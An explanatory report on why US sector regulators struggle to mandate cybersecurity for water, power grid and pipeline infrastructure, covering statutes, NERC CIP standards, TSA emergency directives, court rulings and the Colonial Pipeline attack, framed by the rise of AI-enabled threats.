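# Why sector regulators struggle to mandate security against AI-enabled threats

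## How cyber rules for US infrastructure are made

Sector regulators are government agencies that each oversee one industry, such as drinking water, electricity or pipelines. In the United States, Congress set up most of them to deal with safety, prices or public health, and they took on computer security only later. Since the late 1990s, federal officials have tried to get infrastructure owners to protect their computers, mostly by persuasion and in some sectors by binding rules. Some of those rules are still in force, but Congress let others lapse, and some were dropped after lawsuits.

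Attackers' use of AI makes cyber rules for infrastructure more urgent. An AI-enabled threat is an attack in which AI finds the weakness, writes the attack code, or plans and runs part of the operation. The target and damage may be the same as in an ordinary cyberattack, but the attacker needs less skill and time.

The best-documented attempts to impose security rules, and the best-documented failures, are American, so the account is mainly American too.

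### What the rules protect

The usual legal definition of critical infrastructure, adopted in 2001 shortly after the September 11 attacks, covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would badly damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidential directives have since sorted these systems into 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Deciding what to include has always been difficult. Between 2003 and 2006, the Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks.

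Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that work physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. A controller at a waterworks compares a sensor reading with a target set by an engineer, then switches a pump on or off. It works the same way whoever set the target, so an intruder who can change the target or feed in a false reading can overfill a tank or put too much of a treatment chemical in the water. Similar tampering with a breaker can black out a neighbourhood. Many controllers stay in service for decades, and their designers often assumed that only on-site staff would have access to them. Operators are also slow to install software fixes, because that can mean stopping the plant.

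### Who oversees whom

Each sector has a federal agency responsible for it, called its sector agency, but that role alone doesn't give the agency power to make rules. For example, the Department of Energy is the sector agency for energy, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the binding security standards for the high-voltage grid.

| System | Who regulates its security | Legal basis | Cybersecurity in the text? |
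|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with states doing most inspections | Safe Drinking Water Act | Partly: larger systems must assess the security of their computers |
| High-voltage grid | FERC, with the industry-funded body NERC | Federal Power Act, section 215 | Yes |
| Local electricity distribution | State regulators | State law | Depends on the state |
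| Pipelines | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | The TSA's governing statute | No express power; a general duty to secure transport |

The grid has the clearest law. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, includes "cybersecurity protection" in its definition of a reliability standard. NERC drafts the standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject, but it does not write the text. The section excludes local distribution, as well as Alaska and Hawaii. A power company may therefore own a transmission substation covered by federal security rules and, a few streets away, distribution equipment that is not.

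The rules for water are less clear. Under the U.S. Code's *Community water system risk and resilience* provisions, every system serving more than 3,300 people must prepare an emergency plan and assess its risks, including the security of its "electronic, computer, or other automated systems". The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* explains that the EPA receives only the system's own certification that it has done this work, which the system renews every five years. The Congressional Research Service also reports that fewer than 10 percent of community water systems serve 10,000 people or more, though these supply 84 percent of customers. The EPA therefore has to deal with a few large utilities and a great many small ones.

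The TSA relies on broad statutory language for its pipeline rules. After a long list of duties, the U.S. Code lets the agency's administrator exercise other transport-security powers the administrator considers appropriate, within the limits of the law.

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 to coordinate all 16 sectors, and it mainly advises and assists. CISA can order federal agencies to fix weaknesses in their own systems, but it has much less power over private operators. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to learn who owns an exposed system so that it can warn the owner, who can ignore the warning. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) orders CISA to write a rule making operators report serious incidents to the government, but the law doesn't require operators to prevent them.

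CISA is also short of people. Press reports in 2025 said that up to a third of its workforce could leave. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams. In October 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency's latest strategy, which relies on deeper partnerships with industry.

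### Four routes to a requirement

An act of Congress gives a security requirement its strongest legal basis. A member introduces a bill, committees amend it, both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. This can take weeks after a national shock or many years without one, and broad support does not guarantee success. In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme of security rules for chemical plants, but the Senate never took up the bill and the programme lapsed. Once an act is in force, operators have few grounds to challenge it in court. Because they cannot object that Congress skipped a procedure or explained itself badly, they have to show that the act breaches the Constitution, which is hard when it regulates a national industry.

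Most acts leave the details to an agency, and then a second clock starts. The ordinary way to make a binding federal rule is notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes a proposal, with its reasons and usually an estimate of costs.
2. Anyone may send comments, often for two or three months.
3. The agency works through the comments, answers the significant ones and revises the text.
4. It publishes the final rule, with a date by which operators must comply.

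A rule commonly takes two or three years to make. CISA's incident-reporting rule has taken longer. Congress passed the law in 2022, and CISA published its proposal in April 2024. CISA then missed the statutory deadline for the final rule, and a shutdown of its parent department disrupted the schedule further (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). On 28 September 2026, operators were still waiting for the final rule and key details were uncertain (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026).

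Operators can challenge a finished rule on the grounds that the statute doesn't authorize it, that the agency skipped a required step, or that the rule is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or badly explained. If a company raised a problem in its comments and the agency didn't answer, the company can cite that in its challenge. A thorough reply helps the agency defend the rule. Industry often prefers this slow process. Two American railway associations, ASLRRA and AAR (2024), told a federal appeals court that it lets their members put their views on the record, obliges the agency to respond, and brings a separate analysis of the burden on small businesses.

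An interpretive rule, in which an agency announces what it believes existing law already requires, is much faster. It skips notice and comment, so the only delay is the time the agency's lawyers need to write it, which may be a few months. But an interpretive rule has no legal force of its own and may not add new duties. Challengers therefore argue that the document creates new duties, or that the agency has misread the statute. They can ask for a stay, a court order suspending the rule while judges decide whether it is lawful. A stay can lead an agency to drop a rule before the court decides. For example, the EPA withdrew its 2023 memorandum on water-system inspections after a stay, according to a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams.

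Emergency directives are the quickest route, but only some agencies can issue them. By statute, the TSA's administrator can issue a security directive without notice or comment after finding that it must come out "immediately in order to protect transportation security". The directive expires after 90 days unless a board of officials from several departments ratifies it, and the TSA must review it every year. The TSA has used this power for pipelines since 2021. The Secretary of Energy can also order emergency measures for the power sector, but only during a declared grid emergency.

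The U.S. Code lets anyone with a substantial stake in a TSA order challenge it directly in a federal appeals court, normally within 60 days. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected a challenge by two railway companies in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. The companies argued that a permanent threat is not an emergency, because an emergency is something sudden, like a fire or a flood. The judges conceded that this had "intuitive appeal" but pointed out that six national emergencies had each lasted more than 25 years. They also held that the TSA's duty to weigh costs against security covers regulations and not directives, so directives are both faster to issue and subject to less scrutiny of expense. Yet they thought directives were probably the wrong tool for permanent, elaborate programmes, and were reassured by a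 formal rule that the TSA had proposed in November 2024. When they ruled, the TSA had taken no further step towards finishing it.

*Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in January 2026, shows how tempting the emergency shortcut is. In August 2022 the TSA proposed cybersecurity measures for large airports and received hundreds of comments. It withdrew the proposal in November for further discussion, then imposed substantially the same measures as an emergency in March 2023. The TSA won, partly because the airport had not raised some of its objections with the agency first, so the judges could not consider them.

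### How judges read an agency's powers

In nearly all of these disputes, the main question is whether the agency's statute gives it enough authority. For forty years, agencies had an advantage under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in 1984. When a statute was unclear, a judge had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the law differently.

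The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that. The Court held that judges must use their independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute. The ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Judges may still consider an agency's view, especially on facts within its expertise. If the best reading is that Congress left a choice to the agency, judges must respect that choice and make sure the agency stays within the limits of its authority. Older decisions that upheld particular agency actions still stand.

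The effect varies by sector. FERC hardly needs deference to defend a cybersecurity standard, because its statute explicitly covers cybersecurity. The TSA's statute has no such wording for railways or pipelines, but it gives the agency a broad duty to secure all transport. In *Grand Trunk*, the judges found enough power in a "mosaic" of the TSA's provisions, and also relied on a tradition of deferring to the executive on national security. The EPA is in a weaker position because it administers a public-health law that explicitly addresses computer security only in relation to risk assessments and emergency plans, and it would struggle to claim the same tradition of deference. An agency that wants to base a security mandate on an old safety law once needed only a plausible reading of it, but now has to persuade a judge that the reading is correct.

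### Why operators may underinvest, and their reply

The usual case for mandates is that an operator bears only part of the harm when its systems fail. In a hypothetical example, a water company faces a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost the company $2 million and its customers $50 million. The company's expected loss is $20,000 a year, while the combined expected loss is $520,000. A fix that removes the risk for $100,000 a year would save the region money overall, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

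Infrastructure failures can spread beyond the operator whether or not hackers cause them. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to beg residents to turn down their thermostats and forced carmakers to halt production. The Congressional Research Service uses the fire to illustrate this. It also cites a 2011 study in which many infrastructure owners thought that government would, or should, cover the wider costs of a terrorist attack. Operators can also hope to benefit from their neighbours' precautions without paying for their own.

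Operators mostly accept that security matters but object to the cost and method of mandates. Many water systems are small and have no security staff, and they often cannot raise their rates freely because a state commission or city council sets them. When Iowa sued over the EPA's memorandum, its attorney general predicted significantly higher water bills in small and rural systems (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule*, 2023). A litigant has an incentive to overestimate the cost, but nobody disputes that these systems have thin budgets. It is less clear that thin budgets count against mandates, since a town that cannot afford to secure its pumps still exposes its customers to the risk. They are at least as good an argument for grants.

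The complaint about the EPA's method is stronger. AMWA, which represents large water utilities, warned that the approach would not improve security and could expose sensitive information. More generally, an inspector with little technical training can check a document far more easily than a controller, so rules tend to focus on documents. For example, a utility can file the certificate that water systems already send to the EPA on time while its pump controllers are still open to the internet.

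## 1998 to 2020: voluntary security, and binding rules for the power grid

For most of the two decades after 1998, federal officials agreed with operators that mandates were the wrong way to secure water systems and pipelines. They published advice and passed on warnings but left security decisions to the owners. Congress did authorize binding rules for the high-voltage grid, in response to an accidental blackout.

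### The partnership policy

President Bill Clinton's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), issued in May 1998, gave the government until 2000 to reach a basic level of protection and five years to become able to protect the country's critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. After that, any interruption was to be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated" and do little harm.

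Each sector got a lead agency, the forerunner of today's sector agency. The EPA was responsible for water, the Department of Energy for electric power and the Department of Transportation for pipelines. A senior official from the agency would find a counterpart in the industry, and the two would help write a plan to find and fix the sector's weak points, detect attacks and recover from them. Clinton also wanted owners to set up a private centre for exchanging warnings. Several industries later built their own, including WaterISAC, which water associations founded with the EPA in 2002.

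Clinton preferred that operators take part voluntarily. He called market incentives the first choice and allowed regulation only after "a material failure of the market" to protect the public. He told officials to avoid adding regulation or unfunded mandates where they could. The argument for this was practical as well as political. Operators knew their own pumps and networks and the government did not, so it needed them to reveal weaknesses and report attacks, which companies have a reason to hide if they expect a fine.

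But regulating only as a last resort requires evidence that the market has failed, and an agency that depends on volunteers sees only what they choose to show it. The EPA had this problem with water systems. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its vulnerability to terrorism and send the assessment to the EPA. The law did not require systems to update their assessments (Congressional Research Service, *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector*, 2025). The EPA's funding for water security then fell from about $175.6 million in 2002 to about $22 million in 2012.

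The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Better Address Risks to the Security of the Nation's Drinking Water* (2013), which did not cover cybersecurity, found that the agency needed better planning before it could measure whether water systems were becoming better prepared. The inspector general blamed this partly on the agency's limited authority and its voluntary programme. Presidential directives had put the EPA in charge of protecting the water sector without giving it power to require security measures. The inspector general advised the EPA to ask Congress for more authority to collect and use information from water systems.

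### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

Senators Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the most serious attempt of the period to legislate security standards for all sectors. Their bill covered only the most critical systems, those whose loss could cause mass casualties or catastrophic economic damage. In the original version, government and industry would jointly draft security practices that would become mandatory after a set time. Lieberman explained in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) that the practices would be general principles, so each company could choose how to meet them. Regulators call this a performance-based rule because it sets the result and leaves the method to the operator.

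Business groups still saw the bill as more regulation, and Lieberman concluded he could not get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. The sponsors therefore made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them partial immunity from lawsuits after an attack. According to Congressional Digest, the change removed the regulatory authority that the bill would have given the Department of Homeland Security.

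The Senate agreed to take up the weakened bill on 26 July 2012, by 84 votes to 11, but a motion to end debate failed in August, by 52 to 46. Before the next vote, a virus wiped 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and attackers disrupted the websites of several large American banks for weeks. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The motion failed again on 14 November, by 51 to 47, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*.

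Opponents still objected after the standards became voluntary, partly because they thought the standards would not stay that way. The bill let agencies that already regulated infrastructure adopt and enforce them, and Republican opponents argued that this made the word "voluntary" meaningless, as Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012* reported. They had some reason to worry, because the grid's cyber standards had gone from voluntary to enforceable in under five years.

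The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, objected that government would still be too involved in writing the standards. It had "lobbied fiercely" against the bill for a year, according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a co-sponsor, said she had asked the Chamber for better wording on legal immunity and received none.

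Senator Chuck Grassley questioned the competence of the Department of Homeland Security. He pointed out that it had spent nearly $500 million on its security programme for chemical plants and, after five years, had only begun to approve plans for more than 4,000 sites. His doubts were fair, but they were a reason to choose a better regulator. The SECURE IT bill he preferred focused on sharing information about threats and would not have set standards under any regulator. Opponents also complained that the majority leader had cut off amendments, and this objection let senators vote no without opposing cybersecurity.

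### Executive Order 13636 and the EPA's answer

Lieberman had urged President Barack Obama to issue an executive order if the Senate failed to act. Obama signed Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. A president can tell executive agencies how to use the powers they have, but cannot give them new ones or protect companies from lawsuits. The order therefore relied on voluntary cooperation and existing regulatory powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) explains.

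The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, to lead work on a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, with five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The order also required agencies to decide whether their existing powers would let them make the framework mandatory, and to propose changes if not. The White House said in 2014 that this requirement applied only to the EPA, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Department of Homeland Security. The president cannot direct independent regulators such as FERC in this way, and they oversee much of the infrastructure.

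The EPA reported that its existing requirements were sufficient and that it would manage cyber risk to water systems through a voluntary partnership. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, announced this in the White House's *Strengthening Cyber Risk Management* (2015). He wrote that the market offered the most effective incentives and that officials would now identify rules that were too burdensome.

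The EPA had little apparent basis for its confidence. The security duty Congress had given water systems was the one-time assessment, which they had finished about a decade earlier, and the agency's own inspector general had just told it to ask for more authority. If the EPA had found its powers insufficient, it would have had to propose a remedy, probably to the same Congress that had rejected a voluntary bill, which may have made "sufficient" the easier answer. That answer also left the EPA in an awkward position in 2023, when it tried to base a cybersecurity mandate on the same statute.

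### The 2018 water law

Congress returned to water in October 2018 with section 2013 of America's Water Infrastructure Act. It replaced the one-time assessment with one that utilities must review every five years, and that covers natural hazards as well as attacks. About 9,600 systems must comply. They make up roughly 19 percent of community water systems but serve almost 93 percent of the people who get water from one. The U.S. Code sets the first deadlines by size:

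| People served | First certificate due |
|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 31 March 2020 |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 31 December 2020 |
| 3,301 to 49,999 | 30 June 2021 |

Each system must finish an emergency plan within six months of its assessment.

The 2018 law reduced the information the EPA receives. Under the 2002 law, utilities sent the agency their assessments. Under the 2018 law, each utility keeps its assessment for five years and sends a certificate, which may contain only the system's identity, the date, and a statement that the utility has done the assessment. Congress also told the EPA to plan how to destroy the old assessments or return them.

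This secrecy is sensible because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a central store of every utility's weak points would be a tempting target. But the secrecy also means that nobody in Washington can tell a careful assessment from a careless one without sending an inspector to read it.

The EPA also has little power to order security measures. According to WaterISAC's *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle*, the law requires no particular standard, method or tool. A utility's emergency plan must include strategies for improving cybersecurity, but the law doesn't require the utility to carry them out.

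A separate section lets the EPA issue orders when an attack or threatened attack "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and local authorities have not acted. The EPA can use that power in a crisis at a single plant, but it is a poor basis for a general rule.

In 2022 the EPA Office of Inspector General found that 19 percent of the systems covered, serving 40 million people, had not even certified their assessments and plans. Congress had authorized $25 million a year in grants for 2020 and 2021 to help utilities act on their plans, but appropriated none of the money.

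According to Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, lawmakers' reluctance to burden the smallest utilities blocked minimum security standards for water utilities for most of two decades. That can't be the whole explanation, because Congress could have exempted small systems and set standards for the rest. The 2018 law already exempts systems serving 3,300 people or fewer from assessments.

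### The TSA's pipeline guidelines

The TSA had authority to regulate pipeline security. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, to send pipeline operators security recommendations and, if the department thought it appropriate, to issue regulations and enforce them. The TSA issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018, but it made no regulations.

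The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the voluntary system for pipelines in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). The TSA listed the 100 pipeline systems that carried the most fuel, which together moved about 85 percent of the energy in the country's pipelines. It asked their operators to accept two kinds of visit, one to review company policy and one to inspect critical sites. Operators could refuse, though TSA officials said none ever had.

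The weakness was in the TSA's own capacity. Its pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2012 and 2013, one in 2014, and six in each year from 2015 to 2018. It carried out no company reviews in 2014, which officials blamed on travel limits during federal budget cuts and on a reorganization. To meet its target of visiting each company every two or three years, the branch needed to do 15 to 23 reviews a year. It reached 23 in the first ten months of the 2018 fiscal year. Six of the ten operators GAO interviewed thought the reviewers' level of cybersecurity expertise might be a problem.

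The TSA had not updated its method for ranking pipelines by risk since 2014, and no outside expert had reviewed the method since the agency introduced it in 2007. For five years, the agency had also not tracked whether companies carried out the recommendations from its company reviews.

Operators also decided which of their sites were critical, and the TSA inspected only those. The operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems had named none. Three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of vague criteria. TSA officials replied that they had questioned these companies closely, and that the companies had enough spare capacity to do without any one site. That may be true of some of them, since many pipelines run in parallel and operators can reroute fuel. But the arrangement also gave companies a reason to name no critical sites, because those that named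 none had no site inspections.

Don Santa, who headed the trade association for interstate gas pipelines, defended flexibility. He argued in BloombergQuint's *Watchdog Finds Significant Weakness in U.S. Pipeline Security* that binding rules tend to go out of date almost immediately. The TSA's voluntary guidelines also went out of date. The agency first revised them after seven years, and the revision left out parts of NIST's framework. NIST updated the framework the next month, and the TSA had no schedule for updating its guidelines to match.

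### The 2003 blackout and the law that followed

Early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators didn't notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had failed to trim, and shut down. Their power shifted to other lines and overloaded them. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure began to spread, and within minutes it had blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area that was home to about 50 million people.

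The joint U.S.–Canada task force that investigated the blackout found no sign of an attack, but it did find that FirstEnergy had broken the grid's operating standards, which NERC had written but could not enforce. Utilities had created NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout, and relied on peer pressure to make members follow its rules. Peer pressure worked less well once the wholesale power market opened to competition in the 1990s and neighbouring utilities became rivals. NERC and much of the industry were already asking Congress for enforceable standards before the blackout. The first recommendation in the task force's final report of April 2004 was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. The report also made recommendations on physical and computer security.

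Even then the law took two years. The reliability provisions were part of a large energy bill, and in November 2003 a motion to end debate on it failed in the Senate by 57 votes to 40, largely because of a dispute about legal protection for makers of a petrol additive. Congress passed a new version, the Energy Policy Act of 2005, by 275 to 156 in the House and 74 to 26 in the Senate. It added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The grid's cyber mandate passed as two words, "cybersecurity protection", within the reliability provisions, whereas the sponsors of the 2012 bill had to win a vote on cybersecurity alone.

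Under Section 215, FERC was to certify a single organization to write and enforce the standards. The organization had to be independent of the companies it regulated but still give them fair representation. FERC certified NERC in July 2006, and the first general reliability standards became binding in June 2007.

NERC had already adopted a temporary, voluntary cyber standard in August 2003, the month of the blackout, and by 2006 had replaced it with eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. They covered identifying critical equipment, managing security, training and vetting staff, controlling electronic access, guarding buildings, maintaining systems, responding to incidents and recovering from them.

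In January 2008, FERC's Order No. 706 approved all eight standards and told NERC to change them. One change was to delete a clause that let companies apply the standards according to their "reasonable business judgment", which could have excused almost any omission.

### How a CIP standard is made and enforced

Between 2008 and 2020 a standard usually went through these steps:

1. Anyone could ask for a new standard or a revision, and FERC could order one. A NERC committee then appointed a drafting team, made up mostly of engineers and security staff from utilities.
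2. The team published a draft for comment, usually for 45 days, and answered the comments.
3. Registered voters balloted on it in segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and regulators. At least three quarters of the voters in the pool had to take part, and the draft needed two thirds of the vote, weighted by segment. If it failed, the team revised it and tried again.
4. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, adopted the standard and filed it with FERC.
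5. FERC generally published a proposal, took comments, and then approved the standard or sent it back. Companies often had a year or more to comply.

FERC cannot write the standards itself, partly because the grid crosses into Canada, where governments that use NERC's standards would be unlikely to accept rules written by an American agency. Congress also wanted the people who run the equipment to draft the rules, and it told FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

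This arrangement limits FERC. If it sends a weak standard back, the old one stays in force, or no standard applies if there wasn't one before. FERC can approve a standard and order improvements at the same time, as it did in Order No. 706, but it then has to wait for another round of drafting and voting. In 2010 FERC objected that the industry could use the ballot to defeat its orders, and NERC changed its rules so that its board could intervene.

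How long this takes depends on the subject and the pressure to act. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a large substation near San Jose, California. FERC ordered a standard on physical security in March 2014 and gave NERC 90 days to write it. NERC delivered it in May, and FERC approved it in November. A standard on supply-chain security took much longer. FERC ordered it in July 2016 and approved it in October 2018, and it took effect in October 2020.

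NERC delegates most enforcement to regional organizations, which numbered six by 2020. Every three years, they audit the companies that run the main control centres, and they audit others less often. Auditors ask for proof that the company has met each requirement, such as access logs, training records, lists of who holds which password, or evidence that staff evaluated new software patches within 35 days. Companies report most violations themselves.

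The regional organization proposes a penalty or negotiates a settlement, and NERC reviews it and files it with FERC. The penalty or settlement takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to examine it. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day under the 2005 act and has since risen with inflation. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the CIP standards. NERC did not name the company, but reporters soon identified it as Duke Energy. A fine shows that a company broke a rule, but not whether following the rules makes the grid harder to attack.

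### Which equipment the standards cover

The first CIP standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, a flaw that GAO later found in the pipeline programme too. In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 29 percent of generation owners and operators, and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners, had identified at least one critical asset.

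Unlike the TSA, NERC could require companies to change how they identified critical assets. It replaced their judgment with fixed thresholds, and FERC approved the present system of three grades in November 2013. The system took effect in July 2016, more than eight years after Order No. 706. That was slow, but when GAO examined the TSA in 2018, pipeline operators were still deciding for themselves which of their facilities were critical.

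The standards apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Each system takes its grade from the facility it serves:

| Grade | Typical facilities | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The largest control centres | The full set of requirements, with the strictest versions of some |
| Medium | Power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more; substations at 500 kilovolts or more, and some smaller ones | Most of the same requirements |
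| Low | Everything else in the high-voltage system | A basic plan covering staff awareness, physical and electronic access, and incident response |

The grading is meant to direct the most spending to facilities where a failure would spread furthest. It also puts most facilities in the low grade, so an attacker who disabled many small ones at once would meet only basic defences.

Section 215 excludes local distribution, the lines that deliver power to homes and shops, because the Federal Power Act has left those lines to the states since 1935. In practice, the standards apply at about 100 kilovolts and above. The engineering argument for the exclusion is that a fault on a local line cuts power to a district, while a fault on the transmission network can cascade, as it did in 2003.

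A 2015 attack in Ukraine shows the risk of leaving most power distribution equipment out of the federal rules. According to GAO, the attackers used deceptive emails to get into the networks of three utilities, took over the system that managed distribution, and opened breakers, cutting power to 225,000 customers for several hours. In the United States, state regulators and the companies themselves are largely responsible for protecting such equipment.

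### Why the grid got binding rules

A common explanation for the grid's binding rules is that Congress gave FERC explicit power, the industry helped write the rules, and companies could recover the cost from customers. All of this is true of the grid, but much of it also applies to pipelines.

The department in charge of pipeline security had explicit power to regulate from 2007 but did not use it. The 2007 law allowed regulation if the department thought it appropriate, so doing nothing was lawful. Section 215, by contrast, created an organization to produce standards and gave FERC the power to insist on them. Explicit power therefore doesn't ensure that an agency will write a rule, though it matters a great deal once someone sues over one.

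Industry involvement was just as common where rules stayed voluntary. Pipeline associations worked with the TSA on its guidelines, and the White House called NIST's framework "industry-developed". The sponsors of the 2012 bill promised companies a part in writing the standards, but the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill. The grid's process does seem to lead companies to accept the rules. Companies that have approved a standard by a two-thirds vote are in a poor position to challenge it in court, and none of the major court cases over cyber mandates has been about a CIP standard.

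Cost recovery has the same limitation. The 2005 act required FERC to let companies recover, through their transmission rates, all prudent costs of complying with the standards. But FERC also sets the rates of interstate gas pipelines, and three days after the September 11 attacks it promised the electricity, gas and oil companies it regulates that it would approve prudent spending on security. Pipeline operators could therefore pass on much of the cost, yet binding rules did not follow. Cost probably matters more for water, because a utility that serves a few thousand people has few customers to share the bill.

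Power companies also depend on one another physically, so each has a reason to want its neighbours bound by rules. FirstEnergy's untrimmed trees cut off customers in New York. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with water systems, which are generally not connected, so an attack on one leaves the next town's supply running. Pipeline operators depend on one another less than power companies do, because they can often reroute around a damaged section.

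The grid also differed from pipelines because the blackout gave Congress a reason to act that lobbyists could not easily dispute, at a time when the industry was already asking for enforceable standards. Pipelines had no comparable shock until May 2021.

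## Pipelines since 2021: emergency orders in place of a rule

Pipelines got binding security rules after a ransomware attack that, as far as investigators could tell, never reached the systems that run the pipeline. In early May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, whose 5,500 miles of pipe carry petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the New York area, found a ransom note on a control-room computer. DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, had broken into the company's business network, copied data, encrypted files and demanded money to unlock them. Colonial had no sign that the group had reached the operational technology that moves the fuel, but it couldn't be sure, so it shut down the whole line within about an hour to keep the infection from spreading.

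Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators the next month that the attackers had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it. Colonial carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the shutdown lasted about a week. Drivers queued at filling stations, some reportedly filling bags with fuel, and the federal government declared a regional emergency, according to the TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024).

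Under the voluntary system, Colonial had kept postponing a cybersecurity review that the TSA had offered. When members of a House committee pressed Blount about the delays, he blamed the pandemic, among other things. In 2018 TSA officials had told GAO that no operator had ever refused a visit. That may well have been true, but an operator could avoid a review without refusing it by repeatedly rescheduling.

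### The two orders of 2021

The TSA issued its first order, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack. The order took effect the next day and applied to operators whom the agency had told that their systems were critical. The TSA judges this by factors such as how much fuel a system carries and which other industries rely on it.

These operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA, at first within 12 hours of identifying them, and name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. They also had 30 days to compare their practices with the TSA's guidelines, which remained voluntary, and to report any gaps to the TSA and CISA, along with how and when they would close them.

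The reporting duty is broad. Under a later version, the TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024), operators must report malicious software on any business or control system, deliberate damage to communication lines, and events still under investigation that may turn out to be harmless. Even logging in with a colleague's password can count as unauthorized access.

On 19 July the TSA issued another order, this one on protection. It required operators to take specific steps against ransomware and other known threats on both business computers and control equipment, write a plan for responding to an attack, and review the design of their networks. The agency has since kept the reporting and protection orders separate and renews each on its own timetable.

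The TSA issued both orders under its emergency power in section 114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The main check on that power is the Transportation Security Oversight Board, which must ratify a directive for it to last beyond 90 days. The board's members are the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defense and the Treasury, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and an official from the National Security Council, though most of them can send someone else.

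The board is a check inside the administration. Its members all answer to the president, and its chair is the homeland security secretary, whose department (DHS) includes the TSA. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten pipeline directives issued between May 2021 and July 2024. The board ratified all ten, the first after 37 days and the rest within 30. It may have done so because it shared the TSA's view of the threat, or because it did not examine the directives closely.

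Ratification can give a directive indefinite effect, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's 2021 note *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The TSA nonetheless set the orders to expire after about a year, so each year it has to decide whether the emergency continues and issue a new document if it does.

### Why the detailed version failed

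The protection order soon ran into trouble, partly because of secrecy. The TSA classed the text as sensitive security information, a legal category that restricts who may see it, because attackers would have wanted a list of the defences that every big pipeline was installing. But the restriction also kept the text from independent engineers, who might have spotted requirements that wouldn't work. The TSA later posted a version of the detailed text on its website.

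The requirements suited office computers better than pipelines. An office can install a software fix overnight and make everyone change their passwords within days. A controller at a remote pumping station may run software whose maker no longer issues fixes, and a newer one may have to wait for a shutdown to be updated. Some controllers have a single password shared by a whole shift, and some do not support multi-factor authentication. Locking a dispatcher out during a pressure surge is also dangerous.

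Fixed deadlines made this worse, because pipeline companies plan shutdowns well in advance. NERC's grid standards already let a power company that can't install a patch write a plan to reduce the risk another way.

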